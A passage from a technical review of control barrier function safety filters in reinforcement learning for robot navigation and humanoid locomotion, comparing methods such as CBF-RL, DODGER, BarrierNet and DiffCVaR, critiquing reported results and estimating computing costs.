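Here ū is the nominal action, u is the corrected one and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty per step is now 0.56 for the proposal of 1.5 m/s and 0.0025 for the proposal of 0.8 m/s, so the learner can distinguish them. The penalty also changes the goal of training by discouraging the policy from entering places where the filter would intervene, even when the best route leads through them.

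Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four tasks, including one in which a point robot takes the shortest path to a goal around obstacles. For a learner like PPO, which samples its actions at random and estimates only the value of states, the penalty clearly helped in the two balancing tasks. It made performance slightly worse in the navigation task, where the best path runs close to the obstacles and safety therefore conflicts with speed. They also found that learners with the filter in the environment converged reliably without any penalty. An inexact critic is not perfectly flat, which may be why aliasing did less harm in practice than it could in theory.

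### How a policy comes to rely on its filter

If the filter corrects every dangerous action the policy proposes, the training data contain no collisions caused by those actions. The policy may therefore learn to steer the robot straight toward the goal and rely on the filter to avoid obstacles, which works well while the filter is on.

The drone experiment shows how strong this reliance can be. The table gives the return of policies trained with the filter at different penalty weights on corrections.

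| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter, but the policy was nearly useless without it. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, although returns varied much more between runs without it (a standard deviation of 50, compared with 14). Every policy, including those trained with a weight of 10, broke the constraints when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, and they warn against removing it even after training with a penalty.

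### CBF-RL: filter in training, then remove it

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to produce a policy that does not need its filter. At each training step, the closed-form formula from the first section corrects the policy's proposal, and the simulator executes the result. The policy also receives an extra reward, which is zero if the proposal met the CBF condition and negative otherwise:

r_cbf = min(a·ū − b, 0) + exp(−‖ū − u‖²/σ²) − 1

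The first term is how far the proposed action falls short of the condition. The rest depends on the size of the correction and never falls below −1, however bad the proposed action is.

In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply this reward by 100 and set σ to 0.5. In the earlier example of a still obstacle 2 m ahead, their unsquared distance barrier with a gain of 1 limits the speed to 1 m/s. A proposal of 1.5 m/s falls short of the barrier condition by 0.5 and needs a correction of 0.5 m/s, so r_cbf is −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13, and the policy loses 113 points. Moving toward the goal at top speed adds at most 20 points per step, so training strongly favors proposing actions the filter would allow.

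In the navigation task, a velocity-controlled point robot moves among randomly placed stationary obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four policies, with and without each of the two components, and tested them in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
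| Extra reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. Adding the extra reward prevented this. Without the filter at run time, however, the policy trained with both was only 0.8 percentage points ahead of the one trained with the extra reward alone, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The training filter helped more when random disturbances, with a standard deviation of 20% of top speed, pushed the robot around. Without a run-time filter, the policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of tests, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the extra reward alone. The choice of test layouts would not explain a gap that large, though repeating the training might change either figure.

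The result for the policy trained with both components is also a reason to keep the filter at run time. The policy's failure rate rose from 1.0% to 7.3% when the filter was turned off, even though the obstacles did not move and the robot knew every position exactly.

Yang and colleagues then used the method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot steered around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to move toward them. For stairs, the barrier was the forward distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, to keep the robot from stubbing its toes. The robot climbed wooden steps 0.14 m high without seeing them, relying on its joint and body sensors. On indoor stairs with 0.3 m risers, it went up and down using the policy trained with CBF-RL, but clipped a riser and stumbled using one trained without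 the barrier. The robot also climbed outdoor concrete stairs with risers of 0.14 and 0.15 m. These tests show that the learned behaviour can carry over from simulation to a real robot. However, Yang and colleagues report no trial counts, so the failure rate is unknown, and they tested only stationary obstacles.

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same training method to a G1 that carries heavy loads, using a barrier for balance instead of collision avoidance. In simulated push tests, the policy trained with the barrier withstood pushes of up to 130 N, compared with 110 N for the policy trained without it, and stayed closer to balance while recovering. It also followed velocity commands better while carrying 10 kg per arm, but worse under random forces at the wrists. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so some of the differences may be due to chance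 variation in training. Aaron Ames, who helped develop modern CBFs, is an author of both *CBF-RL* and *HULK*.

### DODGER: compute the correction, but do not execute it

Park and colleagues object that executing corrected actions gives the policy the wrong experience. The filter steers the simulated robot away from the states that the policy's own actions would have led to. After the designer removes the filter, the robot may reach those states, where the policy has had little practice.

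In *DODGER*, the simulated humanoid executes the nominal action, even when it leads to a collision. The policy issues a new command ten times a second, and a separate, pretrained walking controller moves the legs. A quadratic program (QP) with one parabolic barrier constraint per obstacle, for up to ten obstacles, computes the action a filter would have chosen. The QP could satisfy all its constraints in 99.6% of cases. In the other 0.4%, slack variables allowed constraint violations with a penalty.

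The learner uses this information in part by adding CBF-RL's bounded correction term to the reward, with a weight of 100. A correction of size 0.5 lowers the reward for that step by 63 points, more than the one-off penalty of 55 for a collision. Training therefore mainly rewards the policy for imitating the filter.

The other signal measures how badly the nominal action violates the constraints. The learner converts the worst violation into a number δ between 0 and 0.25, which it treats as the probability that the run ended at that step. The run continues, but the learner multiplies the positive rewards from that step onward by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.25 for three steps in a row, the positive rewards after that count for 0.75³, or 42%, of their normal value.

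Applying this factor to every reward would also shrink the penalties, so a violation would reduce the penalty for a collision. At δ = 0.25, that penalty would fall from 55 to about 41. Park and colleagues avoid this by using a critic that estimates positive and negative rewards separately and applying the factor only to the positive part.

They compared *DODGER* with two versions of CBF-RL, both of which executed corrected actions in training. The first added up the penalties for all detected obstacles. The second, CBF-RL-Min, counted only the most critical obstacle and capped its penalty. They used the same crowd size and 95% convergence criterion as in their comparison of barriers ("Barrier functions for obstacles that move").

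| Method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | Converged after 114 million steps | Converged after 536 million steps |
| CBF-RL-Min | Converged after 277 million steps | 88.5% success after 1,200 million steps |
| CBF-RL | 72.3% success after 600 million steps | 0.4% success after 1,200 million steps |

The gap is large, but not all of it comes from the choice of executed action. CBF-RL and CBF-RL-Min differ only in how they penalise violations, and at the lower obstacle speed that difference determined whether training converged. *DODGER* handles violations differently from both, through δ and its two-part critic, so a fairer test of Park and colleagues' main claim would keep *DODGER*'s learning signals and change only which action the simulator executes. Park and colleagues do not report such a test, or results for a policy that keeps its filter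 after training.

More direct evidence comes from a simpler problem, in which a simulated car drives at 1 m/s past one stationary obstacle and can only steer. This problem is small enough to compute every state from which the car can no longer avoid violating the parabolic barrier. Averaged over five training runs, the critic trained with *DODGER* assigned a high risk to 94.7% of this region, compared with 71.2% for CBF-RL. Its false alarms outside the region covered an area equal to 8.9% of the region's size, compared with 18.5% for CBF-RL. The result fits the argument that filtered training leaves gaps in what the critic learns about danger. But the comparison applies one risk threshold to both critics, and a different threshold could change the difference between them. The region is also based on *DODGER*'s own barrier rather than actual collisions, so a critic could miss part of it and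 still predict crashes well.

### Without the filter, there is no invariance guarantee

A policy deployed without its filter has no guarantee of forward invariance, however it was trained. The theorem requires the executed action to meet the CBF condition at every state the robot reaches. A filter with a feasible QP enforces this, while training only makes violations less frequent in the situations it covered. The probabilistic bounds aren't guaranteed without the filter either, because they assume that the CVaR constraint holds at each step. Yang and colleagues' discrete-time proof covers a controller that always satisfies the condition, so it applies to the filtered robot in training but not to the network they deploy. Dang and colleagues write of their unfiltered policy that "the barrier provides no runtime safety guarantee."

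In *DODGER*'s simulations, the final policy succeeded in 97.27% of runs, which matches 249 of 256, when it could observe every obstacle within range instead of at most ten. That is a good result for a crowd of 20, and some of the seven failures may have been timeouts. However, this is a measured rate, and it could be quite different in a crowd that moves differently. In a trial with real pedestrians, the robot avoided a collision although h briefly became negative ("When the filter is misinformed: sensing, prediction and model errors").

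### Reasons to keep the filter

The main reason to filter actions at run time is the safety guarantee. Another is that, as *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out, a policy outputs an action in the same way whether or not its training covered the situation. A filter can still catch a bad action in an unfamiliar situation, as long as the filter's own model is accurate there.

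*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this protection need not make the robot worse at its task, although people often assume it does. The proof considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The best return with this filter equals the best return that any safe policy can achieve, because the filter leaves every action of the best safe policy unchanged and every filtered policy is itself safe. In the paper's simulated tests, policies trained with filters broke no constraints during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

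A CBF filter for a crowd does not meet the theorem's conditions. In the example with the still obstacle 2 m away, a robot that controls its velocity directly could drive at 1.5 m/s for another tenth of a second and still stop in time. A perfect filter would allow this, but the CBF filter with a gain of 1 halves the robot's speed. The theorem also requires safety with certainty. If an obstacle's velocity follows a bell curve, every state carries some risk of collision, so the set of perfectly safe states is empty. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available, which is still sensible when the theorem does not strictly apply.

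Their result also does not conflict with *DODGER*, because the two studies address different questions. Their result concerns the best policy that training could eventually find for a robot that keeps its filter, while Park and colleagues measured how quickly training produces a policy that can work without a filter.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest experimental case for keeping the filter. They trained four-legged robots to play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line within a time limit and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with that filter in the loop, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter", and keeps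 the same filter at deployment. For comparison, they trained four kinds of policy without a filter and added the same filter afterwards.

| Trained without the filter | Wins without it | Wins with it added | Safe without it | Safe with it added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Run ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on average violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
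| Self-adjusting penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

S2C won 77.5% of its games and played 87.9% of them without a safety violation. Adding the filter after training lowered the win rate for three of the four other policies, and it did not improve safety for the best of them. In a symmetric version of the game, doing this was less harmful, improving safety by up to 22.4 percentage points and changing the win rate by at most 7.4 points, but S2C still won far more often. The results from both games suggest that a policy needs to train with the filter it will have at deployment.

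Wu and colleagues also played the game with a real Unitree Go2 against a person, ten times in each role. S2C reached the line in seven attacks and defended it in seven games, while the best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences. With ten trials per role, these differences could be due to chance. Despite its filter, the robot committed a safety violation in two attacks and one defence. The filter is a learned approximation, but Wu and colleagues' proof assumes a perfect one, so keeping a filter guarantees safety only if the filter itself is guaranteed to work.

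### Reasons to remove it

Researchers who remove the filter doubt that its guarantee would hold on their robots. A filter for a humanoid usually treats the robot as a point or a disc that follows velocity commands. The legs follow those commands imperfectly, so the robot's actual motion may violate the condition that the filter enforces. Yang and colleagues add that noisy position estimates make an explicit filter hard to use, whereas a policy can learn to handle noise in training. Their humanoid policy receives the last five observations and can average over them, while a basic filter uses only the latest estimate.

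These are good reasons to distrust the guarantee but weaker reasons to remove the filter, because the unfiltered policy depends on the same sensors and legs. A designer can also smooth the filter's inputs or add a margin for tracking errors. But a filter with inaccurate inputs can do harm, for example by braking for an obstacle that is not there.

Removing the filter also simplifies the software. Dang and colleagues note that a run-time filter needs a simplified model of the robot, the barrier's gradient and a solver, in addition to the network. How much computing time the robot saves without the filter depends on the number of constraints. For a single obstacle, the one-line formula would take almost no time to compute, but a crowd requires a QP with many constraints ("Computing time on the robot and in training").

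A designer can use the training methods developed for unfiltered robots and still keep the filter at run time. In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, this combination had the highest success rate, 99.0%, and kept it under random disturbances. The extra reward trains the policy to need few corrections, which limits the damage if the filter fails, and the filter catches most of the remaining mistakes. Nobody has reported the same comparison for *DODGER*'s policy in a moving crowd. An added filter there might prevent some of the remaining collisions, or it might stop the robot where it would otherwise have found a way through.

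## Learning through the filter: differentiable quadratic programs

When the filter is part of the simulated environment, the training algorithm learns its effects by trial and error, even though they can be calculated from the constraints. A differentiable safety layer computes how the executed action would change if the nominal action, or any number in the constraints, changed slightly, and makes this information available during training. The policy can then also learn to choose some of the filter's settings, such as the risk level β, which the designer would otherwise have to fix.

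### Differentiating the solution of a QP

Training algorithms adjust a neural network by backpropagation, which starts from a measure of how good the output was and applies the chain rule backward through the network to find how each layer's inputs affected that measure. Most layers are explicit formulas with simple derivatives. A QP with several constraints usually has no such formula, so a solver finds the solution iteratively. Recording and differentiating every iteration is possible but takes a lot of computation. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) avoids this by differentiating the conditions that the solution must satisfy, regardless of how the solver found it.

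With several constraints, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − ū‖² subject to aᵢ·u ≥ bᵢ for every i.

At the solution, each constraint has a multiplier λᵢ, which measures how hard it pushes the action away from the nominal one. The solution and its multipliers satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

u = ū + Σ λᵢaᵢ

λᵢ(aᵢ·u − bᵢ) = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ·u ≥ bᵢ

A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint binds, meaning that the solution lies exactly on that constraint's boundary.

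Now let the inputs change by small amounts dū, daᵢ and dbᵢ. The solution and multipliers change by du and dλᵢ, and the equations must still hold:

du = dū + Σ (λᵢ daᵢ + aᵢ dλᵢ)

λᵢ(aᵢ·du + u·daᵢ − dbᵢ) + (aᵢ·u − bᵢ) dλᵢ = 0

These equations are linear in du and dλᵢ, so a computer can solve them directly. If the solution lies strictly inside a constraint's boundary, λᵢ is zero and the equation gives dλᵢ = 0, so a small change to that constraint does not affect the solution. If λᵢ is positive, the equation becomes aᵢ·du = dbᵢ − u·daᵢ, which keeps the solution on the boundary as the boundary moves.

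Backpropagation does not need the full matrix of derivatives. It needs only the product of that matrix with the gradient from the later layers, which takes a single linear solve. Amos and Kolter's QP solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix to find the solution, so the gradients add little to its cost. (For costs in practice, see "Computing time on the robot and in training".)

The derivative does not exist when the nominal action lies exactly on a constraint's boundary, where the filter is about to switch on. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, note that such states form a set of measure zero, so their analysis can ignore them.

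### Which gradients survive when a constraint binds

With one binding constraint and a fixed direction a, the equations reduce to du = dū + a dλ and a·du = db. Taking the dot product of the first with a and using the second gives dλ = (db − a·dū)/‖a‖². Therefore

du = (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²) dū + (a/‖a‖²) db

The matrix in front of dū removes the component along a and leaves the rest unchanged. Changing the nominal action therefore does not move the executed action along a, the constrained direction, but changing b does.

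The risk level and any extra safety margin ΔR both enter through b. For the Gaussian CVaR constraint, b contains the term κσ, where κ depends on β. It also contains −α₀h, and with the extra margin the barrier is h = ‖p‖² − (R + ΔR)². Differentiating gives

∂b/∂β = −σ(κ + z)/β, with z = Φ⁻¹(β)

∂b/∂ΔR = 2α₀(R + ΔR)

κ + z is always positive because the average of the tail lies beyond the tail's threshold. Raising β therefore loosens the constraint, and raising the margin tightens it.

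The person in this example is 2 m ahead and approaching at 1 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The combined radius is 1 m and the gain is 1, so a = (−4, 0) and b = 1 + 0.8κ. If the policy outputs a velocity of (1.5, 0.3) m/s, β = 0.1 and no extra margin, the filter returns (−0.60, 0.3) m/s. The table shows what happens when the policy changes one output at a time.

| Policy output | Change | Effect on the executed velocity |
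|---|---:|---|
| Forward nominal speed | +0.1 m/s | None |
| Sideways nominal speed | +0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s more sideways |
| Risk level β | +0.01 | Retreat slows by 0.009 m/s |
| Extra margin | +0.1 m | Retreat speeds up by 0.05 m/s |

If a slower retreat would increase the return, the gradient raises β and shrinks the margin. If a slower retreat would lead to a collision, the gradient does the opposite. The forward proposal stays at 1.5 m/s in both cases.

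When the constraint does not bind, the whole gradient passes to the nominal action, so β and the margin receive gradients through the filter only at steps where the filter intervenes. The executed speed also becomes more sensitive to β as β decreases, changing by 0.32 m/s per unit of β at β = 0.5, by 0.95 at β = 0.1 and by 6.8 at β = 0.01. The same small change in β therefore affects the robot's speed about 20 times as much at the cautious end of this range as at the permissive end.

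In the earlier example with two stationary obstacles, both constraints bind, and small changes to the nominal action don't change the executed action, but changes to the margins do. Adding 10 cm to the margin around the obstacle ahead changes the velocity by about (−0.05, −0.03) m/s, and adding 10 cm around the other changes it by about (0, −0.07) m/s. With a separate margin for each obstacle, the policy can therefore adjust the executed action in any direction, whereas a single shared margin would move it only along one line.

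### How the missing gradient affects learning

The loss of gradient is a general property of filters that choose the closest permitted action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) proves, for permitted sets shaped as zonotopes (a class of convex polytopes), that the filter's matrix of derivatives has less than full rank whenever the filter changes an action. If the gradient points exactly along the correction, the filter removes the gradient and training can remain stuck.

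This is a serious problem for their learner, which gets its gradients by differentiating a physics simulator. They add a penalty proportional to ‖u − ū‖² to the training loss. In the example, the penalty pulls the forward proposal from 1.5 m/s toward the executed −0.60 m/s. They also consider another filter, the ray mask, which moves every action toward the centre of the permitted set. This keeps some gradient in every direction, but it also changes actions that were already safe. In tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, they found that safeguarded training need not reduce performance.

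Markgraf and colleagues, whose work on action aliasing appears in the previous section, compared differentiating through the filter with leaving it in the environment. With TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, differentiating did slightly better on a pendulum but clearly worse on a quadrotor, an energy system and a navigation task, where several training runs failed to converge. Differentiating through the filter removes part of the gradient whenever a constraint binds, whereas with the filter in the environment, aliasing removes that part only if the critic has learned the filter's effect perfectly.

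Markgraf and colleagues then tried two remedies: the same kind of loss penalty that Walter and colleagues used, and a second critic that estimated how much correction the policy's actions would need in the future. On every task, at least one of these made the differentiable version match or outperform a filter in the environment with a penalty on corrections. The loss penalty did better in the navigation task, where the best actions tend to lie on the boundary of the permitted set. The second critic did better in the other three tasks because it could also move the policy's proposals into the interior of that set.

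Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs produce the same network at every step of training if the algorithm samples its actions at random and uses a critic that estimates only the value of states. The update needs the derivative of the proposed action's probability, and the policy computes that probability before the filter acts, so the filter's derivatives don't enter the update. The proof covers basic algorithms such as A2C but not PPO, which modifies the update, although PPO also uses sampled actions and a state-value critic.

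A system can therefore contain a differentiable QP but not benefit from its gradients in training. Whether the gradients help depends on how the designer connects the QP to the learning algorithm.

### BarrierNet: learning how fast to approach

The gain α₀ is an obvious setting to learn, because a fixed gain has to suit every situation. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, multiply it by a positive factor p(z), which a neural network computes from the observation z. For a robot that controls its acceleration, the chain of two barrier conditions has a factor in each link:

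ψ = ḣ + p₁(z)α₁h, and ψ̇ ≥ −p₂(z)α₂ψ

The network also outputs the nominal action, and the QP is its last layer. Xiao and colleagues train the network to imitate an existing controller, which they run to collect examples. The difference between the network's action and the existing controller's gives a gradient at the QP's output, and backpropagation carries it through the KKT equations to the nominal action and the factors. Unlike the sampling algorithms, this training uses the QP's derivatives.

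Xiao and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe whatever the network learns, provided that the factors are positive and vary smoothly enough with the observation. The proof also relies on the usual conditions, including a correct model of the robot, a feasible QP and continuous control. Their higher-order examples depart from the proof by setting to zero the term in ψ̇ that accounts for p₁ changing over time. If p₁ falls by 1 per second while α₁h is 3, the missing term is −3, and the QP enforces a looser condition than the one in the proof. This term does not arise for a velocity-controlled robot, because its barrier condition contains no derivative of p₁.

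In their navigation experiment, Xiao and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot and one stationary obstacle with a radius of 6 m. They collected 100 trajectories from a conventional CBF controller and trained three networks to copy them. The network without a filter hit the obstacle. The network with a fixed-gain filter avoided it but took a wider path than the examples, and its commands jumped near the obstacle. BarrierNet, which also has a filter, avoided the obstacle and stayed close to the examples. Both filtered networks still avoided the obstacle when the researchers enlarged it after training.

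Both filtered networks were trained with a QP as the last layer, so the difference between them shows the value of learned gains. The test measures how closely the network copies the conventional controller, so it does not show that BarrierNet finds better routes than that controller.

In a separate experiment on merging traffic, BarrierNet learned to imitate an optimal controller that took about 30 seconds to compute a solution. The cars had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The optimal controller kept exactly that gap for part of the journey, and BarrierNet sometimes fell slightly below it between control updates. Ordinary networks had no safety filter, and their gaps varied from one training run to the next.

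Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, also found that building the constraint into the controller helped. They compared a projection layer with a layer that expresses the permitted actions through a set of parameters. In numerical experiments, controllers with either layer performed better than one with a separate CBF filter.

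The designer has to fix the number of constraints before training, but in a crowd the number of people nearby keeps changing. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest including more constraints than necessary and enabling them when required.

### DiffCVaR: learning how much risk to take

*DiffCVaR* replaces the ordinary CBF constraints with the CVaR constraints for uncertain motion. A graph encoder first processes the robot's observations. It represents the robot and the obstacles as nodes in a network and combines information along the links between them, so the policy can take account of how people are placed relative to one another. From this encoding the policy outputs

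- a nominal action ū,
- a risk level βᵢ for each obstacle in the QP, and
- an extra margin ΔRᵢ around each of these obstacles.

The QP then finds the action closest to ū that satisfies the constraints with those settings. The risk levels can total at most 0.5. The settings on Wang and colleagues' project page allow an extra margin of up to 1.5 times the combined radius of the robot and obstacle, so the protected radius can grow to 2.5 times its original size.

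These limits leave the policy a lot of influence over the filter. In the worked example, the largest margin would extend the protected radius to 2.5 m around a person 2 m away. Even at β = 0.5, the robot would then have to retreat at 1.72 m/s, which exceeds its top speed of 1.5 m/s. A policy can therefore make the QP infeasible by setting too large a margin.

With a single obstacle, learning β and the margin makes no new behaviour possible. Every action that satisfies the constraint at a small β or with a large margin also satisfies it at β = 0.5 with no margin. A policy fixed at these most permissive values could produce the same motion by proposing it as the nominal action. Any benefit must therefore come from easier learning. For example, raising a margin may be a simpler way to learn to keep away from a person than adjusting the velocity separately for every position of the robot.

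With several obstacles, the policy can choose how to divide the risk budget among them. Suppose two other people are walking away while the person in the worked example approaches. An equal split gives each person a β of 0.17, and the robot has to retreat at 0.55 m/s. If the policy gives 0.48 to the approaching person and 0.01 to each of the others, the required retreat falls to 0.42 m/s. The bound on the whole trip is unchanged because the total is the same.

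In Wang and colleagues' first version, the critic estimates the value of states, and the policy is a probability distribution over the QP's inputs. If training samples those inputs and applies the standard update, Markgraf and colleagues' result suggests that the QP's derivatives play no role, although Wang and colleagues describe the gradients as passing back through the QP to the policy. The policy could still learn suitable risk levels and margins, since they are part of the sampled action and affect the reward. The benefit would then come from training with the filter and letting the policy set its parameters, and the QP would work equally well without being differentiated.

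### RA-MPC-CBF: a policy that sets only the risk level

RA-MPC-CBF combines a CBF with model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then replans. The learned policy outputs only β, while the planner chooses the robot's motion, including which side of a person to pass.

During PPO training, the policy interacts with a CVaR controller, which returns whether it found a solution and how safe the result was. The reward favours risk levels that keep the problem feasible. At deployment, a different controller converts β into an extra safety margin in ordinary CBF constraints, tries several candidate plans in order of priority and executes the first feasible one.

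PPO can learn the risk level from this feedback alone, treating the controller as part of the environment. The smaller output should also make the policy's task easier. However, the controller at deployment enforces a margin instead of the CVaR constraint, so a probability guarantee for that constraint applies only if the designer can show that the margin is large enough to satisfy it. The developers report that the method improved safety without losing efficiency in simulated crowds with different numbers of obstacles and noise levels.

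### DiffCVaR's results in two versions

Wang and colleagues released the first version of *DiffCVaR* in May 2026 and later revised it substantially. The table gives the success rates for the wheeled robot among 20 obstacles, with 500 runs per method in each version. The rule in the last row, which Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed, takes the smallest feasible β at each step.

| Method | First version | Revision |
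|---|---:|---:|
| DiffCVaR | 66.2% | 97.0% |
| BarrierNet | 64.4% | 83.2% |
| Plain policy with post-hoc filter | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive CVaR rule, no learning | 56.2% | 52.0% |

In the revision, *DiffCVaR* leads every other method by a margin far too large to be chance. It failed in 15 of 500 runs, while BarrierNet failed in 84. In the first version, the two differed by only 1.8 percentage points, which is well within chance, and *DiffCVaR* collided in 33.8% of runs. (The success rate of about two thirds in the discussion of the trip bound comes from the first version, as does the earlier comparison of fixed and adaptive risk levels.)

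The most important change was to the policy's observations. The first version's policy observed only the nearest visible obstacle, so the robot could not compare the gaps between people and might step out of one person's way into another's path. The revised policy observes the whole crowd through the graph encoder, and its QP includes up to three obstacles. Wang and colleagues also raised the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to 20.

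The adaptive rule involves no training, and its success rate fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance, so the test does not seem to have become easier. BarrierNet improved by 19 points although it ignores uncertain motion, so better risk modelling cannot explain all of the improvement between versions.

### How much of the gain comes from the safety layer?

In the revision's ablation, the graph-encoder policy without a safety layer succeeded in 80.4% of runs, 15 points better than the plain policy with a post-hoc filter and about the same as BarrierNet. Nearly half of *DiffCVaR*'s 32-point lead over the filtered plain policy is therefore present without any safety layer.

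The remaining 16.6 points, from 80.4% to 97.0%, come from adding the layer and training with it. The reported baselines don't include the graph-encoder policy with a post-hoc filter, so the results don't show how much of this gain comes from having a filter and how much from end-to-end training.

The plain policy gives a rough estimate of how much a post-hoc filter would help the graph-encoder policy. In the revision, the plain policy collided in 41.8% of runs, so it succeeded in at most 58.2%, and the post-hoc filter raised this to 65.0%. A similar gain of about 7 points would bring the graph-encoder policy to about 87%, leaving about 10 points attributable to end-to-end training. This is only a guess, since the effect of a post-hoc filter varies between policies. In the first version, adding a post-hoc filter to three learned policies on two kinds of robot changed the success rate by between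 −0.6 and +5.0 points.

Even with the missing baseline, several explanations would remain, because *DiffCVaR* trains with the filter, lets the policy choose the risk levels and margins, and may also use the QP's gradients. One could separate these effects by training the same graph-encoder policy with a fixed-parameter filter in the environment, then letting the policy choose the parameters, and finally adding the gradients.

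The results of the first version are too weak to support Wang and colleagues' claim, on that version's project page, that joint learning "eliminates the optimality gap" of post-hoc filtering. With a velocity-controlled robot, *DiffCVaR* succeeded in 72.4% of runs and the best policy with a post-hoc filter in 71.6%. The revision gives much stronger evidence for the complete system, but the policies it compares differ in more than how they use the filter.

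### Inconsistent figures in the revised comparison

The success and collision rates in the revision's main table are new, but the average returns, travel times and minimum distances are the same as in the first version. For *DiffCVaR* with the wheeled robot, both versions give a return of 2.38, a travel time of 6.86 seconds and a minimum distance of 0.70 m.

These figures cannot all describe the revised policy. The average return includes runs that end in a collision, and each collision subtracts 20 points. Cutting the collision rate from about a third to a few percent should have raised the return considerably, even without the larger reward for reaching the goal. The ablation table also gives an average travel time of 14.4 seconds for the revised policy, more than twice the figure in the main table. The old columns were probably left in by mistake.

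If 14.4 seconds is correct, the revised robot may achieve its high success rate partly by waiting or taking longer routes. The main table doesn't establish whether it is slower than the other methods, because their times may also come from the first version.

### Larger and different crowds

Wang and colleagues also tested the policies in crowds that differed from those in training. The table shows success rates from the first version for a velocity-controlled robot, again with 500 runs per entry. In one test, the obstacles used the ORCA collision-avoidance method instead of the social force model. The other two tests changed either the number of obstacles or their radius.

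| Test | DiffCVaR | Plain policy with filter | Fixed-β CVaR filter, no learning | Plain policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As in training | 72.4% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.8% |
| ORCA obstacles | 65.2% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| 30 obstacles | 44.2% | 39.8% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Radius 0.5 m instead of 0.4 m | 61.6% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 51.4% |

With 30 obstacles, every method dropped by 28 to 29 percentage points. *DiffCVaR* still outperformed the plain policy with a filter, but its learned risk levels did not reduce the drop. Wang and colleagues describe its result as a 30.8% relative improvement over the plain policy, which corresponds to 10.4 percentage points.

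No single lead over the filtered policy is clearly larger than chance could produce, but the leads average about 4 points across the four tests, which would be unlikely from the choice of test crowds alone. Adding a filter to the plain policy raised its success rate by about 5 points in every test, but only to roughly the level of the CVaR filter with no learned policy, so learning contributed little to finding a way through the crowd when the policy could observe only one obstacle.

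## Computing time on the robot and in training

A filter has to return an action before the next control step, which gives it 0.1 seconds in the simulated crowds. Yang and colleagues run their humanoid policy 50 times a second, which would give a filter at most 20 milliseconds. Training has no such deadline, but it can call the filter hundreds of millions of times. In both cases, the computing time depends mainly on how many variables and constraints the optimization has.

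### Counting variables and constraints

The robot's action in these studies usually has two components, such as forward speed and turning rate. With the closed-form CVaR constraint, N obstacles with M motion modes each give a QP with two variables and N·M linear constraints, plus the limits on the action. Only each obstacle's strictest mode has any effect, so the filter can give the solver just N of these constraints.

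The sampled form of CVaR adds a threshold variable for each obstacle and another variable for each of that obstacle's L samples. With N obstacles, the optimization problem has 2 + N(L + 1) variables and N(2L + 1) constraints.

| Obstacles | Closed form, 3 modes | Sampled, 100 samples |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | 2 variables, 9 constraints | 305 variables, 603 constraints |
| 20 | 2 variables, 60 constraints | 2,022 variables, 4,020 constraints |

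(In the 2025 crowd study, Wang and colleagues print the program with one set of L extra variables for all obstacles. That version is smaller but stricter, because each variable has to cover the worst obstacle for its sample.)

Small risk levels require many more samples. For a 95% chance of a safe 144-step trip, β could be at most about 0.00012 for each of three obstacles. Getting even one sample in a tail that small takes about 8,400 samples per obstacle, and the program would then have about 25,000 variables. The closed form takes the same amount of computation at every β.

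Sampling doesn't always require such a large program. In the continuous-time constraint, uncertainty about an obstacle's velocity only shifts H, so sample j gives H = a·u + cⱼ with the same a for every sample. The same samples are therefore worst for every action, so the filter can sort the cⱼ, average the lowest fraction β, and give the solver one linear constraint per obstacle.

Sorting L numbers usually takes time proportional to L·log L, so the time to build the constraints from samples grows as N·L·log L, compared with N·M for the closed form. For 20 obstacles with three modes each, the closed form needs only 60 short formulas. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang and colleagues name the computation that sampling requires as a drawback of their 2025 method, but they give no computing times for either form.

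### Why the discrete-time constraint is harder

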